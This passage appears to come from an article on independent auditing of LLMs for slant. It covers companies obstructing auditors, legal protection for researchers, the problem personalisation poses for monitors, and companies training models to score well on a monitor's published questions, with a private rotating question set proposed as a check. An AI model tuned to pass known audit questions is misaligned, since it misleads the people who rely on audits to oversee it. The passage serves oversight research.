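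Companies could also obstruct audits of their models. Some social media firms have taken legal action against researchers, and Metaxa and Engler ask legislators to protect people who audit and monitor LLMs. They argue that companies would benefit from better evidence about their products, though this is less likely to persuade a company that expects the evidence to be unfavorable.

Personalisation is harder to solve with money or legal protection. A monitor that uses fresh accounts will miss slant that comes from a user's stored history, while one that uses real accounts needs volunteers who will share the answers models give them for years. Outsiders also need the monitor's questions to check its results, but companies could train their models to do well on exactly the questions it publishes. A monitor could publish most of its questions, keep a changing set private, and check whether models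 do noticeably better on the public ones.
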